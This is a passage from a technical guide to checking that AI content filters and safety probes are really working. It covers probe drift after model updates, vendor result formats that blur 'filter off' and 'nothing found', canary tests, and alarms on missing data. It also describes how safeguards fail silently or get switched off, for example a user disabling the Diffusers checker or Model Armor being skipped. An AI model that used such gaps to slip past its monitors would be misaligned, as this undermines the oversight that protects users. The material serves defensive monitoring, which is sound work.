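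The comparison of the methods covered 156 combinations of model, dataset and layer (the stage of the model's computation that the probe reads), all from the first group of updates.

| Method | Share of large changes that it detected | Share of smaller changes that it correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| A rule based on AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| The estimate from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
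| Counting the flagged harmless prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |

Counting is simpler than the estimate and detected slightly more, so a team with enough stored prompts has little reason to use the formula. With only 1,000 prompts, though, a 1% threshold produces about ten flags, and a drop from ten to five could be chance. Shire and Kim used 1,000 prompts in the first group of comparisons and 5,000 in the second.

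If the rate has moved, the team can choose a new threshold from the new scores for the same prompts. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts have to resemble the product's real traffic, or the new threshold will be wrong for its users.

Resetting the threshold may not restore the old detection rate. On one dataset, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the Mistral-7B update that raised false positives most, but only 35.1% after the update with a reset threshold. A team can't detect this loss with harmless prompts alone, so it also needs a set of labelled harmful prompts to run after each update.

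Only one of the 18 comparisons produced a large loss of detection, and Shire and Kim state that nothing general follows from a single case. They did not examine any company's deployed system, and they assumed, rather than observed, that a developer would replace a model without adjusting its probe. A developer who trains the model and the probe together could easily recalibrate the probe before each release. The assumption is more plausible where one team maintains the probe and another decides when to update the model.

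Updates meant to make a model safer may need the most care. Shire and Kim further trained copies of one Mistral model, some on general instructions and others on safety data. After training on the safety dataset that did not overlap with their test prompts, the probe's false-positive rate was 5.5 to 5.8 times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as after general training. They trained only one copy on each dataset, so another run might give a different ratio. In these tests the safety training led the probe to flag more, but its threshold no longer gave the false-positive rate it was set for.

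## How to record "not enabled" and "nothing found" as different results

A developer can tell whether a filter was off or ran and found nothing only if the filter's reply, or the log entry made from it, differs between the two cases. Some vendors' formats make the difference clear, while others barely show it. Even when the format is clear, careless code can record both cases the same way.

### What Gemini returns

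Gemini's cloud interface distinguishes "not enabled" from "nothing found" for answers but not for prompts. Google returns safety ratings for the model's answer under "Block none" but not under the default setting, "Off". Four ratings of "negligible" therefore show that the filter checked the answer, while missing ratings are not evidence that the answer was safe or unsafe.

If the filter blocked the prompt, the reply's promptFeedback field contains the reason. Otherwise the field is empty, so a developer can't tell from it whether the filter passed the prompt or never examined it.

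*Gemini API*, a tutorial on safety settings for JavaScript developers, shows how easy it is to misread a missing rating. Its code asks Gemini for an ironic phrase about a football club and prints the ratings. The output is "undefined", JavaScript's value for something that doesn't exist. The code then repeats the request with different safety settings, and the output is the same. The tutorial's explanation is that all the filters were set to be ignored, so no category was triggered.

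This explanation has three mistakes. The code actually sets all four filters to their strictest level. The second printout repeats the ratings from the first request, which used the default settings. And "undefined" means the reply contained no ratings, not that a filter ran and found nothing. A reader who copied the code could mistake missing ratings for the result of a safety check.

Google now recommends its newer Interactions interface for all new development, according to *Migrating to the Interactions API*. A block is easy to notice there because the request fails with an error whose code gives the reason, such as "safety" or "jailbreak". An ordinary request returns status 400, but a streamed one sends an error event and a background one ends with the status "failed", so a team that counted only the 400s would miss the other blocks.

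If no filter blocks the request, the status is "completed", as it would be with the filters off. Google's *Gemini Interactions API* lists no top-level field for safety ratings or for whether a filter ran, and its sample replies contain neither. It does list safety_settings, so a reply might repeat the developer's settings, which would show that the filter was on but not that it had worked.

Google documents that the new interface still accepts both "off" and "block_none". If it returns no ratings, developers can't tell the two settings apart, and they can't follow Firebase's advice to choose "Block none" and apply their own policy to the ratings. Google still fully supports the older interface, so a team that relies on the ratings should check that the new one returns them before migrating.

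### Formats that keep the states apart

Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* describes an output field in Diffusers, the company's library for generating images. The field, nsfw_content_detected, holds True or False for each image, or None if the library could not perform the check for NSFW ("not safe for work", mostly sexual) content. But another field in the same output holds the flagged images themselves, and there None can mean either that no check took place or that the check flagged nothing.

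The third value can help someone find a fault. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported getting None for very explicit images. Another member replied that the field should contain True or False for every image, so something might be missing from the setup. If the field had contained False, the user might have blamed the classifier for missing obvious cases.

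A user can also erase the difference between "not enabled" and "nothing found". In *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a user disabled the check after it flagged their picture of a toy flying a plane, and made the library report False every time. Any program that later read the output would have treated every image as checked and clean.

Google's Model Armor, a separate service for screening prompts and answers, has the most complete result format of the three vendors compared here. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* gives each filter an executionState, which records whether it ran, and a matchState, which records what it found. A clean result has an executionState of "EXECUTION_SUCCESS" and a matchState of "NO_MATCH_FOUND". If a server error or a missing permission prevents the filter from running, the executionState is "EXECUTION_SKIPPED", and a message can give the reason.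 The reply also has a field for the filter version.

Model Armor also combines the filters' results into an overall match field, which a developer can still misread because it has only two values in use, "match" and "no match". If the jailbreak filter lacks a permission and the other filters find nothing, the overall result would presumably be "no match", even though the filter most likely to flag a problem never ran. A second overall field, invocationResult, would contain "PARTIAL" to show that some filters had failed or been skipped, so a program needs to read both fields.

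A filter can also be missing from the reply. In Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*, one sample reply lists five filters and another lists four, with no entry for the filter that finds sensitive data. The second sample's settings probably did not include that filter. A program can detect this only if it has its own list of expected filters.

According to Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, when developers connect Model Armor directly to Gemini, Gemini's reply indicates blocks but doesn't include results for individual filters, which developers have to look up in Google's logs. Promptfoo adds that if Model Armor is unavailable, Google's platform can skip it and continue. An application that read only Gemini's reply would then receive an ordinary answer.

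Amazon Bedrock reports how much of the content it examined. Its *ApplyGuardrail* response gives the number of "guarded" characters and the "total" number, with a matching pair for images. If a guardrail examined 2,000 of an essay's 20,000 characters, a result of "nothing found" would apply to only a tenth of the essay.

AWS's *GuardrailImageCoverage* defines "total" as all the images in the request, guarded and unguarded. *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* defines it only as the total characters "by the guardrail coverage", which doesn't settle whether text outside the guardrail counts. A team could find out by sending a request of known length with only half the text covered by the guardrail.

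Bedrock's list of findings is less helpful because, by default, it contains only what the guardrail detected. In a sample from AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), the guardrail takes no action and the assessment is empty. Only the usage counts indicate which policies ran, with one unit each for the topic and content policies and none for the word policy. These counts are an unreliable substitute for a status, because in another sample the guardrail masks a person's name but the only count shown for the personal information policy is zero.

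A developer can set outputScope to "FULL" to include in the output what the guardrail looked for but did not detect. This doesn't work for word filters or custom patterns, so a team that relies on those still has to infer a clean result from an empty list.

| Format | If no check took place | If the check found nothing | Where the two look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's older interface | No ratings | Ratings such as "negligible" | The feedback on the prompt |
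| Gemini's Interactions | A completed answer | A completed answer | The sample replies |
| Diffusers | None | False | The field for flagged images |
| Model Armor, called directly | No entry, or "skipped" | "Success" and "no match" | The overall match field |
| Bedrock's ApplyGuardrail | No characters guarded | Characters guarded, and no action | The default list of findings |

Azure's error object, described earlier, separates a failed check from a clean one, but only for an application that looks for it.

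### How software merges the states again

Some code turns a missing value into "no". In Gemini's sample reply for a blocked answer, only the category that caused the block has a "blocked" field, and Google's Python sample prints False for any category without one. This is reasonable because the rest of the rating shows that the filter ran. But if a developer's code also prints False when the whole rating is missing, a filter that is off will appear to have approved everything.

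The programming language can matter too. Google's Python sample goes through the list of ratings one at a time. If the list is missing, Python stops with an error, which alerts the developer to the problem. The Go version of the sample would print no ratings and carry on, because Go treats a missing list as an empty one. A Python developer might stop the crash by substituting an empty list, which would hide the problem in Python as well.

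Reports can merge the two states even if the original records keep them separate. Suppose the homework service stores one row for each flag, and a weekly report counts the rows for each feature. Chat has 28, essays have two and voice messages have none. The report shows zero for voice whether the filter checked every message or nobody ever connected it.

Charts often have to cover hours without data. The hypothetical filter normally flags 10,940 requests a day, or about 456 an hour. If it is down from noon to three, zeros on the chart would look like a quiet afternoon. Repeating the last value, or joining the points on either side with a straight line, would make the afternoon look normal. A visible gap is less attractive but accurate. The team could also plot the number of requests examined below the number of flags, so that a fall in both is easy to see.

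### Dividing by the number examined

Suppose a filter examined 6,000 of 10,000 requests and flagged 30. The flag rate is 0.5% among the requests it examined and unknown among the other 4,000. A report that shows only 30 flags in 10,000 requests makes the rate look like 0.3%.

Databases use the value null for missing entries. If a column contains 30 ones for flags, 5,970 zeros for clean verdicts and 4,000 nulls, the standard averaging function ignores the nulls and returns 0.5%. If someone replaces the nulls with zeros, the same function returns 0.3%.

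The error can also create a false trend. If the filter examines only 3,000 requests the following week and flags 15 of them, the reported rate will fall from 0.3% to 0.15% because coverage fell, even though the rate among examined requests is still 0.5%.

Without an assumption about the unexamined requests, the team can only put limits on the overall rate. For *N* requests, of which the filter examined *n* and flagged *k*, the share it would have flagged if it had examined them all is

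between *k*/*N* and (*k* + *N* − *n*)/*N*

Here the overall flag rate is between 0.3% and 40.3%. The upper limit assumes that the filter would have flagged every unexamined request, which is very unlikely. If the unexamined requests resemble the rest, the filter would have flagged another 20, for an overall rate of 0.5%. That estimate is too low if harmful requests are more likely to make the filter time out.

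A better option is to check a sample afterwards. Suppose the team picks 400 of the 4,000 at random, runs them through the filter and gets 12 flags. That is 3%, six times the rate among the requests that the filter examined at the time. It suggests about 120 flags among the 4,000, although the true number could plausibly be between about 60 and 210. The overall rate would then be about 1.5%, five times the figure in the original report.

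Coverage also depends on whether the team counts requests or characters. Suppose the homework service receives 9,900 chat messages of 200 characters and 100 essays of 20,000 characters, and the filter scans only the first 2,000 characters of each essay. The filter receives every request and scans 99% of them in full, but it scans only 2.18 million of the 3.98 million characters, or 55%. It would miss a harmful passage near the end of an essay.

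### A result record

The homework service's "flags" field failed because it had to represent several different facts with one list. The application could instead write a record with eight fields for each request and each check:

- Policy version: the rules, model and filter that applied at the time.
- Enabled: whether the team had turned the check on.
- Attempted: whether the application sent the content to the check.
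- Completed: whether the check examined everything it was supposed to and returned a readable reply.
- Share examined: how much of the content the check read.
- Verdict: "found", "nothing found" or "none".
- Action taken: whether the application then allowed, changed or blocked the content.
- Reason for any skip: for example, a timeout or a category that the team had turned off.

The policy version has to identify the rules exactly. Gemini's configurable filters don't have their own version numbers. Google keeps the filter for a released model unchanged but may update it for the next model, so the record needs the exact model version. In Bedrock, the version can be "DRAFT", which won't identify the rules if someone edits the draft later. Model Armor's reply can contain both a specific version and a label such as "LATEST". The team should store the specific version because the label can later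 refer to a different one.

The next table shows the records for six requests that the old field would have stored as either an empty list or a flag. It omits the policy version because it is the same for all six.

| Request | Enabled | Attempted | Completed | Share examined | Verdict | Action taken | Reason for skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threatening message, with the harassment category off | No | No | No | 0% | None | Allowed | Category off |
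| A spoken question, displayed as captions | Yes | No | No | 0% | None | Allowed | Route not covered |
| A very long chat full of abuse | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | None | Allowed | Timeout |
| An essay longer than the filter's limit | Yes | Yes | No | 10% | None | Allowed | Too long |
| A question about photosynthesis | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | Nothing found | Allowed | |
| A threat that the filter flagged, with no code to act on the flag | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | Found | Allowed | |

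The application allowed all six, but only the photosynthesis question is recorded as "nothing found". A search for "found" together with "allowed" would return the lost finding, but also every finding from a monitor, which the team would need to separate out.

The rule for writing the record is that only a completed check may write "nothing found". To enforce it, the application creates the record before it calls the filter and starts with no verdict:

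```
save record: attempted = yes, completed = no, verdict = none

try:
    reply = ask_filter(question, timeout = 2 seconds)
    if reply is readable and covers the whole question:
        save record: completed = yes, verdict = reply.verdict
    else:
        save record: reason = "incomplete reply"
on any error:
    save record: reason = the type of error
```

If the application crashes while it waits, the record still shows an attempted check that never finished. The earlier code instead produced an empty list, which meant "nothing found", whenever something went wrong.

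The rule can be less strict for "found". If the filter detects a threat in the first tenth of an essay and then times out, the finding is still valid whatever the rest of the essay contains. The application can record the finding and act on it while leaving "completed" as "no".

A filter that is off can't record that it is off, so the application or gateway has to write the record. A request that bypasses both will still leave no record. The team can look for these requests by comparing its records with the model provider's count. If the provider billed for 10,000 requests and the service has records for 9,400, the other 600 bypassed both the application and the gateway.

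The record also depends on the check reporting accurately. The Drupal check that passed answers it had never examined might still have been recorded as "completed: yes" and "nothing found". A count of characters read would have been more informative, since it should have been zero.

### The Boeing 737 MAX disagree alert

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack (AOA), the angle at which the wing meets the air. An alert called "AOA Disagree" is meant to warn pilots when the two readings conflict, but on some of the aircraft it could never appear.

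Boeing had intended the alert to be a standard, standalone feature. But according to the company's statement of 5 May 2019 (reproduced by ASDNews, 2019), the software linked it to a separate indicator that displayed the sensor readings. Airlines could buy that indicator as an option (*Boeing says pilot alert on 737 Max was ‘not activated as intended’*, Los Angeles Times, 2019). On a jet without the indicator, the alert stayed off whether the sensors agreed or conflicted.

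Boeing's engineers found the fault in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. An official at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, told Reuters that Boeing waited 13 months before informing the agency in November 2018, after a Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed (Insurance Journal, 2019). Southwest Airlines also learned only after the crash that the alert didn't work on aircraft without the indicator, according to a spokesman quoted by CGTN. Until then, an airline without the indicator could have taken the lack of alerts as evidence that its sensors were working.

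Investigators suspected that wrong data from one of these sensors had set off flawed software in the Lion Air crash and a second crash in Ethiopia. This does not show that a working alert would have prevented either crash. Boeing maintained that the alert only supplemented the main instruments and was not necessary for safe flight. Its December 2018 safety review reached the same conclusion as before, according to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019).

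But even if Boeing was right about safety, it could have told its customers in 2017 which aircraft lacked a working alert. The record for those aircraft needed to show "enabled: no" where pilots and maintenance crews would see it. In *737 MAX Updates* (2019), Boeing promised to remove the ambiguity by giving every newly built MAX a working alert and letting airlines activate it on those already delivered.

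The fault also resembles the optional text filters because it depended on a seemingly unrelated purchase. An airline that declined the indicator was deciding whether its pilots needed to see the raw readings, and had no reason to think it was also giving up the alert.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

In 2025, Microsoft fixed a fault that sometimes left a file out of the audit log when Copilot used it. Normally, if an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log shows that Copilot opened the file for that person. Zack Korman, who reported the fault, points out in Pistachio's *Copilot broke your audit log* that if someone collects a company's files before leaving to start a competitor, the company will want to know which ones.

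Accounts of the fault differ on what was missing. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes access to files without a log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes logged events with information missing, and heise online's *AI assistant* reports an empty entry. These two more detailed accounts suggest that Microsoft recorded the conversation with Copilot but not the file.

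An investigator who searched the log for the name of a stolen file would have found nothing and might have cleared the employee. Searching by the employee's name would have been only a little better, because Copilot can also answer questions without opening any files, and the entries for those conversations would presumably list no file either. The investigator could not have distinguished "no file used" from "file not recorded". If each entry had a required field for the number of files Copilot opened, a zero would mean it had opened none and a blank would mean something had gone wrong.

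The AI Incident Database reports that Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025 but chose not to notify customers. The fix could improve only new log entries. A customer who didn't know about the fault would have no reason to distrust the older ones and could draw the wrong conclusion from them years later. When a team discovers a gap like this, it should add a note to the log with the dates and the kind of entry affected, which is useful even if the missing details can't be recovered.

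### Storage, privacy and older programs

Storing a record for every clean request takes more space than storing only the flags. If each record is 200 bytes and the homework service runs five checks on each of a million requests a day, the records take up one gigabyte a day, or 365 gigabytes a year. A service of that size can manage this, but the team could reduce it by deleting individual records after a month and keeping daily totals for each state.

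Storing only the problems to save space would be a mistake, because a missing record could then mean either that the check found nothing or that it never ran. Daily totals avoid this because they include the number of completed checks that found nothing.

Privacy is a harder problem. The record doesn't need the text of the pupil's question. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft similarly chose to exclude prompts from Copilot's audit log. But even without the text, "Found: self-harm" next to a pupil's name reveals a great deal. The service could store a random identifier instead of the name and let only a few people look up who it belongs to. It should also use fixed codes for the reasons, since an automatic error message may quote the text that caused the error.

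Without the text, the team can't check a request later, as in the sample of 400 above. As a compromise, the team could keep the text of unexamined requests for a few days, run a random sample through the filter once it is working, and then delete the text. The team would have to tell pupils and schools about this, and some schools might refuse.

Older programs written for a yes-or-no value can also misinterpret the new values. Suppose one of them refuses a question if a field called "flagged" is true. In Python and JavaScript, a simple test of that field treats null as false, so an unchecked question goes through, but it treats any non-empty text as true. If the team replaced null with "not checked", the program would start refusing every unchecked question. If the team also put "nothing found" in that field, the program would refuse the photosynthesis question too.

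Adding the new record next to the old field is safer than changing the old field. The team still has to decide what the old field should contain when there is no verdict. "False" fails open and "true" fails closed, so the right value for a homework chat may be wrong for an agent that pays invoices. Neither value is accurate, so the team should replace the old field once the programs that depend on it can read the new record.

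## How to test that a safety check reporting nothing still works

A record can show that a filter ran and found nothing, but not that the filter could still have found a problem. The outdated probe that Shire and Kim tested kept returning verdicts after its model changed, and many of its clean verdicts were wrong. When a filter reports nothing, an operator can first estimate how unlikely that would be if the filter were working, and then send it an input it should catch.

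### What a run of zero findings shows

Suppose a working check flags a share *f* of requests, and that requests are independent of each other. The chance that it passes one request is 1 − *f*, so the chance that it passes *n* in a row is

*P*(no flags, if working) = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the check normally flags one request in 1,000, the chance of no flags in 3,000 requests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Doctors use the same calculation in reverse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues remind surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) that if a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, its risk could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For example, a surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can't rule out a 1% risk of death.

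The 5% is not the probability that the check is working. That also depends on how often checks die. Let *d* be the probability that the check is dead, as estimated before looking at the traffic. A dead check never flags anything, so Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

*P*(dead, given no flags) = *d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ)

If *d* is 1%, the probability after 3,000 silent requests is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0497), or about 17%. The table shows how the probability rises for this check and for one that flags only one request in a million.

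| Requests in a row without a flag | Probability of a dead check, if it normally flags 1 in 1,000 | Probability of a dead check, if it normally flags 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 17% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| 3 million | Almost 100% | 17% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% | 99.6% |

For the rarer kind of finding, 10,000 silent requests leave the operator almost exactly where they started.

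The starting value of 1% matters most when there is little evidence. Starting at 0.1% would change the 17% to 2%, and starting at 10% would change it to 69%. After 10,000 silent requests, those two starting values give 96% and 99.96%, so the choice hardly matters by then. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using what is already known to set the starting value, because values meant to be neutral can give conflicting results when the count is zero. For example, a team that found its filter dead on four of the last 400 days has a reason to choose 1%.

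False alarms make it easier to notice that a filter has stopped working, because they shorten the usual gap between flags. The homework service's filter flags about 1.1% of requests, most of them wrongly, so at average traffic half a minute without a flag would already be suspicious. Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged 0.05% of traffic in their trial, so it would take about 6,000 requests without a flag to be as surprising as 3,000 are for a check that flags one in 1,000. A very accurate filter for a very rare harm, such as help with a weapon, could be broken for days before anyone could tell from the lack of flags alone.

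The calculation also assumes that *f* stays the same, but *f* could fall for reasons unrelated to the check, such as a school holiday. The calculation compares only a working check with one that has stopped completely, so it doesn't account for a filter that has lost half of its ability to detect harm but still flags something.

### Heartbeats and completion counts

The simplest test is a heartbeat, a signal that the filter's program sends at regular intervals. If the signal stops, another program raises an alarm. A heartbeat shows that the program is running, but not that anything is using it. In LiteLLM's sample configuration for Lakera, ordinary requests named no guardrail, so the detector could have sent every heartbeat on time while checking none of the traffic.

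A team can find out whether the application is calling the filter by comparing the number of completed checks with the number of requests. Amazon Bedrock provides metrics for both. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics* describes the count of requests to models, and AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists counts of guardrail calls, errors and interventions, which a team can split into input and output.

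Suppose the models received 100,000 requests in a day and the guardrail received 95,000 calls to check inputs, 600 of which ended in errors. AWS limits how fast a customer can send calls, and it doesn't include the ones it rejects in either the call count or the error count. If it rejected 1,500, the remaining 3,500 requests never reached the guardrail. A team that watched only the error count would see 600 of the 5,600 unchecked requests.

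The two totals won't match exactly even in a healthy system, because a retry counts twice and a blocked prompt may never reach the model. The team has to learn the normal gap and investigate when it changes. AWS defines the guardrail count as requests to its ApplyGuardrail operation, so a team that attaches guardrails another way should check that the count includes those requests. Models called through Bedrock's other endpoint, bedrock-mantle, have separate metrics.

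### Alarms on missing data

Most alarms fire when a number goes above or below a limit, but when a filter fails, the number may disappear instead. According to Grafana, which makes monitoring dashboards, the widely used open-source monitoring system Prometheus doesn't fire an alarm if the alarm's query returns no data. An alarm for "fewer than 30,000 completed checks an hour" therefore wouldn't fire if the filter stopped reporting.

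Prometheus' *Query functions* describes a function called absent, which returns the value 1 when the requested data doesn't exist, so an alarm can fire on missing data. But if the homework service's chat filter and essay filter report under the same name and only the essay filter stops, the data still exists and a general alarm won't fire. Grafana gives an example of a silent failure in which data from one of two regions disappears. According to Robust Perception, a consultancy that specialises in Prometheus, the software can't determine which data should exist, so the team needs a separate alarm for each job. In practice, somebody has to list every check that should be reporting.

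Amazon's monitoring service, CloudWatch, makes the team choose what a gap means. *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation*, an article on AWS's community site, compares the four settings:

| Setting | What CloudWatch does with a gap | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| missing (the default) | Reports "insufficient data" if too few values remain | Numbers that should always arrive |
| notBreaching | Treats the gap as good | Error counts that appear only when there are errors |
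| breaching | Treats the gap as bad | Heartbeats |
| ignore | Leaves the alarm as it was | Alarms that should keep their last state |

It is better to set the alarm on the number of completed checks and treat missing data as breaching, because a busy service should never have an hour with no checks. A count of flags may appear only when the filter finds something, so it looks like an error count. A team that followed the table would choose notBreaching for it, and a dead filter would look healthy.

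In Gruntwork's *Why is the default behavior of embedded service module cloudwatch alarms*, a customer asks about the default after receiving no alarms during a brief outage and then noticing that the ready-made alarms treated missing data as "missing". The customer thought "breaching" would make more sense.

### The antivirus test file

Counting completed checks doesn't show that the filter can detect anything, so the team also needs a canary, a harmless test item that a working check is known to flag. Antivirus companies agreed on one decades ago. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* describes a file of 68 printable characters that contains no viral code and only prints a message when run. Antivirus products that support the file react as if it were a virus. EICAR, the European institute that helped develop it, compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to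 see whether the smoke detector works.

How the file arrives is part of the test. EICAR also supplies it inside a zip archive, and inside a zip within a zip, to show how many layers a scanner checks. AMTSO, which sets standards for antivirus testing, has a web page called *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* that starts downloading the file as soon as the page opens in a browser. If the file reaches the computer, the protection is either misconfigured or below what AMTSO considers best practice. A scanner that recognised the file on a disk but didn't watch downloads would fail this test.

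The homework service can copy this approach with a program that signs in as an imaginary pupil and sends an abusive message through the same gateway as everyone else. Liao's marker test does something similar when the software changes, but a production canary also runs between changes, when passwords expire and servers fail. The service needs a separate canary for each combination of route and harm category. With three routes (chat, essays and voice) and four categories, that makes 12 canaries, or 288 messages a day if each sends one an hour.

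The model may refuse the canary even when the filter isn't working, and a tester who looks only for a harmful answer will then conclude that the filter works. The test therefore has to check for the filter's own verdict. *Handle streaming refusals* explains that on Anthropic's service, the stop reason is "refusal" when a classifier intervenes, whereas the model's own refusal is ordinary text. Both return a success status code, so a test that waits for an error will report a failure even when the classifier has worked.

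Anthropic's 2025 version of the page included a test string that triggered a refusal, so that developers could check how their applications handled one. Nick Frichette reports on the security site Hacking the Cloud that the string no longer worked as of May 2026. While it worked, anyone who could insert it into a prompt could also force a refusal, because the string was public. Teams should therefore keep their own canaries private.

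### Following the finding to a person

A canary test that checked only the filter's log would have missed the NeMo fault. A test of a filter should check what the user would see, by confirming that the imaginary pupil received the block message. For an agent, the canary could be an email that the filter should stop before it reaches a test mailbox. The test fails if the email arrives.

A monitor's findings have to reach whoever is on duty. Google's *Monitoring*, a chapter from its workbook on running large services, points out that an alert rule may not fire until months or years after it is written. By then, the person it is set to notify may have changed jobs. Prometheus' *Alerting* recommends a single test of the whole route an alert takes, through to the email, rather than separate alarms on each component.

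A common test is a watchdog, an alert that fires all the time. A second system monitors this alert and contacts someone when it stops. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* gives two reasons for the second system: the program that delivers notifications may be down, or the organisation's whole network may have lost its internet connection. In either case, an alarm from inside the network would never get out. For a small installation, Stapelberg (2015) describes a version that sends a test alert once a day and emails the owner only if that alert goes missing.

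The second system is easy to leave out. *Always Firing Alerts*, from the database company Yellowbrick, describes a watchdog that sends no notifications because the company routes it to a "null receiver" to avoid unnecessary noise. Unless the customer sets up something else to monitor the watchdog, nobody will be notified if it stops.

A watchdog shows only that alerts get through, because its rule is always true and it keeps firing even when the filter has stopped working. If the canary's own flag produces the alert, one test covers both detection and delivery. A program can confirm most of these alerts, but it can't confirm that a person would read one. An occasional drill, in which someone has to respond without knowing whether the alert is real, tests that. EICAR lists rehearsing a company's procedures among the reasons customers ask for test viruses.

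### How often to send a canary

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems have a formula for this. Such a system may wait for years before anyone needs it, so they test it at fixed intervals. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes the formula from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems:

average share of time in undetected failure ≈ λ*T*/2

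Here λ is the failure rate and *T* is the time between tests. When λ*T* is small, it is roughly the chance that the system fails during one interval. A failure is equally likely at any moment in the interval, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval, until the next test.

If a filter fails once per 1,000 hours on average, it will be down without anyone noticing 1.2% of the time with daily canaries (0.001 × 24 / 2) and 0.05% of the time with hourly ones. The homework service gets 1,000 harmful requests a day, so an average of 12 a day would go unchecked with daily canaries, compared with one every two days with hourly canaries. These requests would come in bursts. With daily canaries, the filter would fail about every six weeks and let through about 500 harmful requests each time.

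HSE limits the formula to systems that face a real emergency no more than once a year, because tests are meant to find a failure before an emergency occurs. The homework service can't meet that aim, since it receives a harmful request every minute and a half. The formula is still useful, because its result can also be read as the average fraction of a test interval that a system spends out of action, as Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*.

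The formula assumes that failures are independent and occur at a steady rate. Software tends to break when somebody changes it, so the team should also run the canaries straight after every release. It also assumes quick repair. The fuller formulas in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) add the repair time to *T*/2. If repairs take four hours, the figures become:

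| Time between canaries | Share of time in undetected failure | Share including a four-hour repair |
|---|---|---|
| A week | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| A day | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| An hour | 0.05% | 0.45% |
| Five minutes | 0.004% | 0.40% |

Sending canaries every five minutes instead of hourly gains very little here, because most of the remaining time is spent on repair. By then the team knows about the fault, so it can stop the service or switch to a backup filter. Lundteigen and Rausand count known downtime only if the equipment keeps operating during the repair. A service that fails closed as soon as a canary gets through is unavailable until the repair is done, instead of running unprotected.

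### What a canary can miss

The formula's least realistic assumption is that the canary reveals every failure. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls the equivalent assumption about industrial tests "overly optimistic for many applications", because a realistic test may be impractical or dangerous.

HSE gives the example of a valve that fails 0.016 times a year. If engineers test it only at a shutdown every four years, it has an undetected failure 3.2% of the time. Adding a partial test every three months, which finds a sticking valve but not one that closes incompletely, reduces this to 1.5%. Even an hourly partial test couldn't reduce it below 1.4%, because the failures it misses would still be found only at the shutdown.

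The same applies to easy canaries. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, from a maker of industrial control systems, splits the formula in two, with *c* as the share of failures that the regular test reveals. If a more thorough test finds the rest at intervals of *L*, then

average share of time in undetected failure ≈ *c*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*L*/2

If the homework service's hourly canaries reveal 80% of failures and a monthly full test reveals the rest, the safety check will be broken about 7% of the time, rather than the 0.05% expected if the canaries revealed every failure. Sending canaries every minute wouldn't noticeably change the 7%, but running the full test weekly would cut it to 1.7%.

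A filter that has lost most of its sensitivity can still catch an obvious canary. In the earlier example of a probe with a threshold of 5, a canary that scored 12 before the update would score 9 after it, so the test would still pass even though the probe now missed both harmful requests. The antivirus file has this limitation by design. Webroot, an antivirus company, compares it to the test button on a smoke alarm, which doesn't test how well the alarm senses smoke.

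A filter may also treat canaries differently from real traffic. Antivirus products typically report the EICAR file under an obvious name, which shows that they recognise it as a test. An AI filter that stores past verdicts could return the stored verdict for a repeated canary without examining it. Changing the wording each time avoids this, as long as the team first confirms that a working filter flags every version. If somebody exempts test accounts from the filter to stop false alarms, canaries sent from those accounts will go unflagged. The easiest way to get them flagged again is to add a special rule that blocks them by name, but then they no longer test how the filter handles real traffic.

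Canaries can distort statistics as well. The 288 daily canaries would add less than 3% to the homework filter's 10,940 flags. But in a category with one real flag a day, an hourly canary would add 24 more, and a report that included them would be useless. The team can subtract the canaries afterwards, using a list of their request numbers that only the reporting program can read. Labelling the requests would be simpler, but it would let other code tell canaries from real requests.

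### When flags fall without explanation

A team can't tell from a passing canary why a filter has started flagging less. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Lee (2026) describes this problem at LG Electronics. Azure's filter had been rating certain messages "high" severity for violence and blocking them. By 28 January 2026 it was rating the same messages "low" and letting them through, although the team had not changed its settings. Lee asked whether the filter had become more accurate, become less sensitive, or had a temporary fault.

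Lee's two examples, both in Korean, asked for the latest IT news and for news about the situation in Yemen. Neither looks harmful, so Microsoft may just have corrected some false positives. But two messages aren't enough to tell whether the filter was also rating real threats lower.

A week later, Lee accepted an answer from a moderator, who supplied filter settings that blocked the sensitive prompts but did not explain why the ratings had changed. The moderator recorded that the customer considered the case resolved, and mentioned answering questions about two filters called "Default" and "DefaultV2".

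A fixed test set would have given Lee's team much better evidence. This is a collection of harmful and harmless messages, labelled by people, that the team runs through the filter every week and never alters. Shire and Kim's method of measuring again after an update works when the team knows about the update. A customer of somebody else's filter may not, so it has to test on a schedule. When the number of flags in live traffic falls, the test set helps to separate the explanations:

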